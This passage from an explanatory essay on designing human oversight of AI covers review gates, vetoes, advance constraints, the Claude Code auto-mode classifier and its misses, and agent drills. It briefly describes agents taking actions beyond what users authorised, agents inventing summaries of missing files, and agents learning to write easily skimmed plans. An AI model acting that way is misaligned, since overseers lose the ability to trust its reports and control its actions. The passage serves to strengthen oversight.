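|---|---|---|
| Gate | Severe or irreversible harm, few cases, time to read each one | Reviewers stop reading if they get too many requests |
| Veto | Most outputs are good, delay is costly, harm develops slowly enough to stop | Somebody has to be watching |
| Delayed correction | People can repair the harm, and there are too many cases to check first | The first people affected get no protection |
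| Advance constraint | The system acts too fast for review, and people can describe the danger beforehand | It misses dangers that nobody foresaw |
| More labels | The same error recurs, people recognise it, and the harm is tolerable until the next version | Improvement is uncertain and late |

Many systems need several kinds of human control at once. *Keeping an Eye on AI* tried out its template for planning oversight in four areas, including automated insulin delivery. A pump that adjusts the dose every five minutes makes 288 decisions a day, so nobody can approve them all. The patient can switch the pump off, the clinic can review a month of readings and change the settings, and the doctor can set a maximum dose. The maximum dose is an advance constraint, and it is the only one of these controls that protects a patient who sleeps through the alarm.

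### Why rare, irreversible harm cannot wait for retraining

Suppose one post in 100,000 leads to an attack on somebody. The platform would see about one such post a month, and a random sample of 2,000 posts would have only a 2 per cent chance of including it. So the engineers would get most of their real examples from people who had already suffered harm.

They would then have trouble proving that retraining had worked. Even if the rate stayed at one in 100,000, a month without an attack would be quite likely. The chance of seeing no attacks at that rate would fall to 5 per cent only after about 300,000 posts, or three months, and by then the model would have changed again.

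Engineers should write invented examples rather than wait for an attack. But invented posts may not resemble real ones, so the platform still needs a gate. It could hold every post that seems to contain a home address, even if most turn out to be harmless garage sale ads.

### Where to spend 100 hours

Suppose the platform has 100 spare hours of reviewers' time this month. At three minutes each, that is enough for 2,000 judgements.

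It could use them to check more decisions about posts before they take effect. Engineers would move the score limits so that 2,000 more posts wait for a reviewer. These posts lie close to the old limits, where the model errs more often, and the model would get 5 per cent of them, or 100, wrong. If the reviewers catch 80 per cent of those errors, they prevent 80.

Alternatively, reviewers could blind-label 2,000 posts to train the next version. Their labels would not correct any decisions on those posts, but the new version will decide 98,000 posts a month without review. To prevent more than 80 errors in its first month, it must cut the error rate on the unreviewed posts by more than 80/98,000, or about 0.08 percentage points.

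If the model currently gets 490 of the 98,000 wrong, that means eliminating about one error in six. If the improvement lasts six months, the labels need to prevent only 14 errors a month to beat the extra reviews, which lowers the threshold to about 0.014 percentage points. The improvement will fade sooner if users invent new slang or the policy team changes the rules.

In general, labels do more good when

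V × d × m × s > N × e × c × t

On the left, V is the number of posts the model decides each month, d is the fall in its error rate, m is how many months the fall lasts, and s is the average severity of the errors it prevents. On the right, N is the number of extra posts people review, e is the share of those posts the model gets wrong, c is the share of those errors that reviewers catch, and t is their average severity.

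The formula assumes that reviewers never reverse a correct verdict. If they reverse 1 per cent of the 1,900 correct verdicts, they add 19 errors. Extra review then prevents a net total of only 61 errors, and the one-month threshold for labels falls to about 0.06 percentage points.

So far, every error has counted equally. Suppose the labels would cut the error rate by 0.2 percentage points, preventing 196 errors a month, nearly all of them wrongful removals of jokes and photographs. Extra review would prevent 80, but ten of those errors involve posts that threaten someone and give her address. If the platform treats each of the ten as 50 times as bad as wrongly removing a photograph, extra review is worth 10 × 50 + 70, or 570 points, and the labels are worth 196, so extra review becomes the better choice.

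If the improvement lasts six months, the labels are worth 1,176 points and again score higher. A manager should be uneasy about this result because it treats enough lost photographs as equal to an attack, although the platform can restore the photographs. It's safer to handle irreversible harm separately from the formula. The platform could first spend as many hours as it needs on posts with addresses, then use the formula to divide the rest. It must also keep any human role that the law requires, whatever the formula recommends.

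The two uses of time also overlap. If reviewers judge the 2,000 extra posts without seeing the model's verdict, each judgement can both prevent an error and supply a blind label. But all these posts lie near the score limits, so the platform should still spend some hours reviewing a random sample of the other posts.

### Agents that work for hours

An AI agent can take hundreds of actions in a single task. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* says people can't approve each one, and recommends using an action's risk, reversibility and sensitivity to choose where a person should decide.

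Many users already supervise agents selectively. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed millions of interactions, including ones with Claude Code. New users, with around ten sessions behind them, interrupt the agent in 5 per cent of turns, and more experienced users do so in around 9 per cent. Experienced users also let the agent act without approval more often. Anthropic sees this as a change of strategy, from approving every action to watching the agent and stepping in.

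The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* is more sceptical, pointing out that experienced users grant much more freedom but don't intervene much more often. The data can't show whether they supervise well. An interruption may stop a dangerous command, or the user may have changed her mind. People who found the agent frustrating may also have given up before they became experienced, so experienced and new users could differ in more than how much practice they've had.

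Relying on a veto may be risky. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), 31.8 per cent of surveyed software practitioners said they paid less attention once an agent had performed reliably several times. One interviewee worried about permissions at first but stopped caring once the requests became familiar. Another thought that following an agent too closely defeated the purpose of using one. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) says that most research on oversight is either conceptual or based on artificial tasks, so there is little evidence about how well such habits work.

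*Keeping an Eye on AI* gives a more direct way to test a veto. The overseers must have the relevant information, notice it and interpret it correctly. They must also be able to act, which includes having the authority, skill and willingness to do so. Finally, there must be an action that would work in the circumstances.

A person who can stop an AI agent may still have very little control over it. Suppose an agent spends the night matching a company's invoices, correcting its accounts and paying suppliers, while an accountant watches a log and can press "stop". The log shows a payment to a new bank account for one supplier, but the entry is on line 4,112 among routine ones, so she'll probably miss it. If she does see it, she may not know that the supplier never changed banks. She may also hesitate to stop the agent, because that would leave the accounts half corrected.

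The company would do better to treat each kind of action separately:

| Agent's action | Relevant facts | Human role |
|---|---|---|
| Correct the accounts | Many changes, all reversible | The agent works on a copy, and the accountant approves the changes together in the morning |
| Pay a known supplier | Frequent, and the bank can delay payment | Payments wait until noon, and she can veto them |
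| Pay a new or changed account | Uncommon and hard to recover | Gate: she telephones the supplier first |
| Delete records or backups | Irreversible and never necessary | The company blocks it in advance |

Approving the accounts together is still a gate, because none of the changes takes effect before morning. Mitchell and colleagues recommend this kind of batch review because it lets people judge related actions together. But approving only the agent's plan would not be enough. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that someone who approves a high-level plan can't catch an error in the details of one action. For example, someone who approves the plan "Pay the outstanding invoices" wouldn't see that one account number is wrong.

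Claude Code's auto mode also sorts actions by the damage they could do. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the agent can read files freely. It can also edit project files, because version control keeps the old copies. A classifier checks riskier actions, such as shell commands, against more than 20 rules, including rules on irreversible deletion and sending internal data outside the company.

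In Anthropic's test on 10,000 actions from its employees' work, the classifier blocked only 0.4 per cent of the harmless ones. It let through 17 per cent of 52 real actions that had gone beyond what the user authorised, though with so few cases the true share could be anywhere from about 9 to 30 per cent. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) hasn't necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. These cases are a good use of human attention because the user knows what she meant.

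The Singapore Consensus would relax approval requirements as agents prove reliable. Cheng and Cheng suggest that repeated approval of similar actions may show that a system can safely automate them, and that frequent overrides may call for new constraints or changes to the model. But tired users may also approve actions without checking them, so a company should relax a requirement only after users have caught errors planted to test their attention, or after an independent audit of the agent's actions.

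Careless approvals can also make the agent harder to supervise. Mitchell and colleagues warn that if developers count these approvals as successes in training, the agent may learn to write confident summaries and oversimplified plans that are easy to skim. They propose tracking whether an agent's style changes as its users tire. They did not observe this effect, but OpenAI's experience with thumbs-up ratings makes it plausible.

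*Keeping an Eye on AI* acknowledges that real-time oversight may be impossible when many agents work together. Baum and Laux think constraints set in advance may still work where agents act too fast for people to react. A company that can neither supervise its agents in time nor describe the dangers beforehand should give them less access.

### Checks after deployment

An organisation can find out whether its arrangements give control only by testing them in use, because having an approval button doesn't prove that people have control. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* recommends measuring whether people detect problems, how well and how quickly they intervene, how much mental effort this takes, and whether the system recovers.

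**Seeded errors.** The accountant's employer could plant a payment with a changed bank account among those waiting until noon, with a safeguard that stops the money from leaving. If she misses it, the company should shorten the list or turn that veto into a gate. Mitchell and colleagues would also test the agent, for example by asking it to summarise a file that someone has deliberately deleted, because an agent that invents a summary can't be trusted to report its own failures.

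The company should hold unannounced drills, including at night, to measure how long it takes to stop an agent. It should time each drill from the agent's first bad action until nothing more happens as a result, including in other agents it has started. If the agent takes 20 actions a minute and the person on call needs four minutes to stop it, it will take 80 more actions in that time. The company then has to decide whether it could tolerate the worst 80 actions the agent could take.

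**Time to restore an earlier model.** OpenAI took about 24 hours to restore an earlier version of GPT-4o, but the time before anyone orders a restoration matters too. Suppose a faulty version of the platform's model adds one error per 100 posts. At nearly 3,300 posts a day, that is about 33 extra errors a day. If the platform takes two weeks to notice and one day to restore the old version, about 460 of the 490 extra errors happen before the repair starts, so earlier detection would help much more than faster restoration. The platform should also rehearse the switch, in case the old version no longer works with its current software, and then look for the posts the faulty version removed.

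A random sample is often too small to show that a correction worked. If retraining prevents 80 of the model's 490 errors, a sample of 2,000 posts would contain about ten errors by the old version and eight by the new one, a difference that could easily be chance. The platform can instead run both versions on the same 98,000 posts and have reviewers judge only the posts on which the versions disagree, without telling them which version made which decision. If there are 1,000 such posts, reviewing them takes 50 hours. If the new version is right on 540 and the old one on 460, the new version made 80 fewer errors.

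The safety manager needs a narrower test for quoted threats. She could collect 400 posts in which people quote threats they have received and 400 real threats in similar words, and keep all of them out of training. A version that allows anything in quotation marks would do well on the first 400 but let through many of the real threats. Until a version passes both halves of the test, she should keep sending these posts to reviewers.
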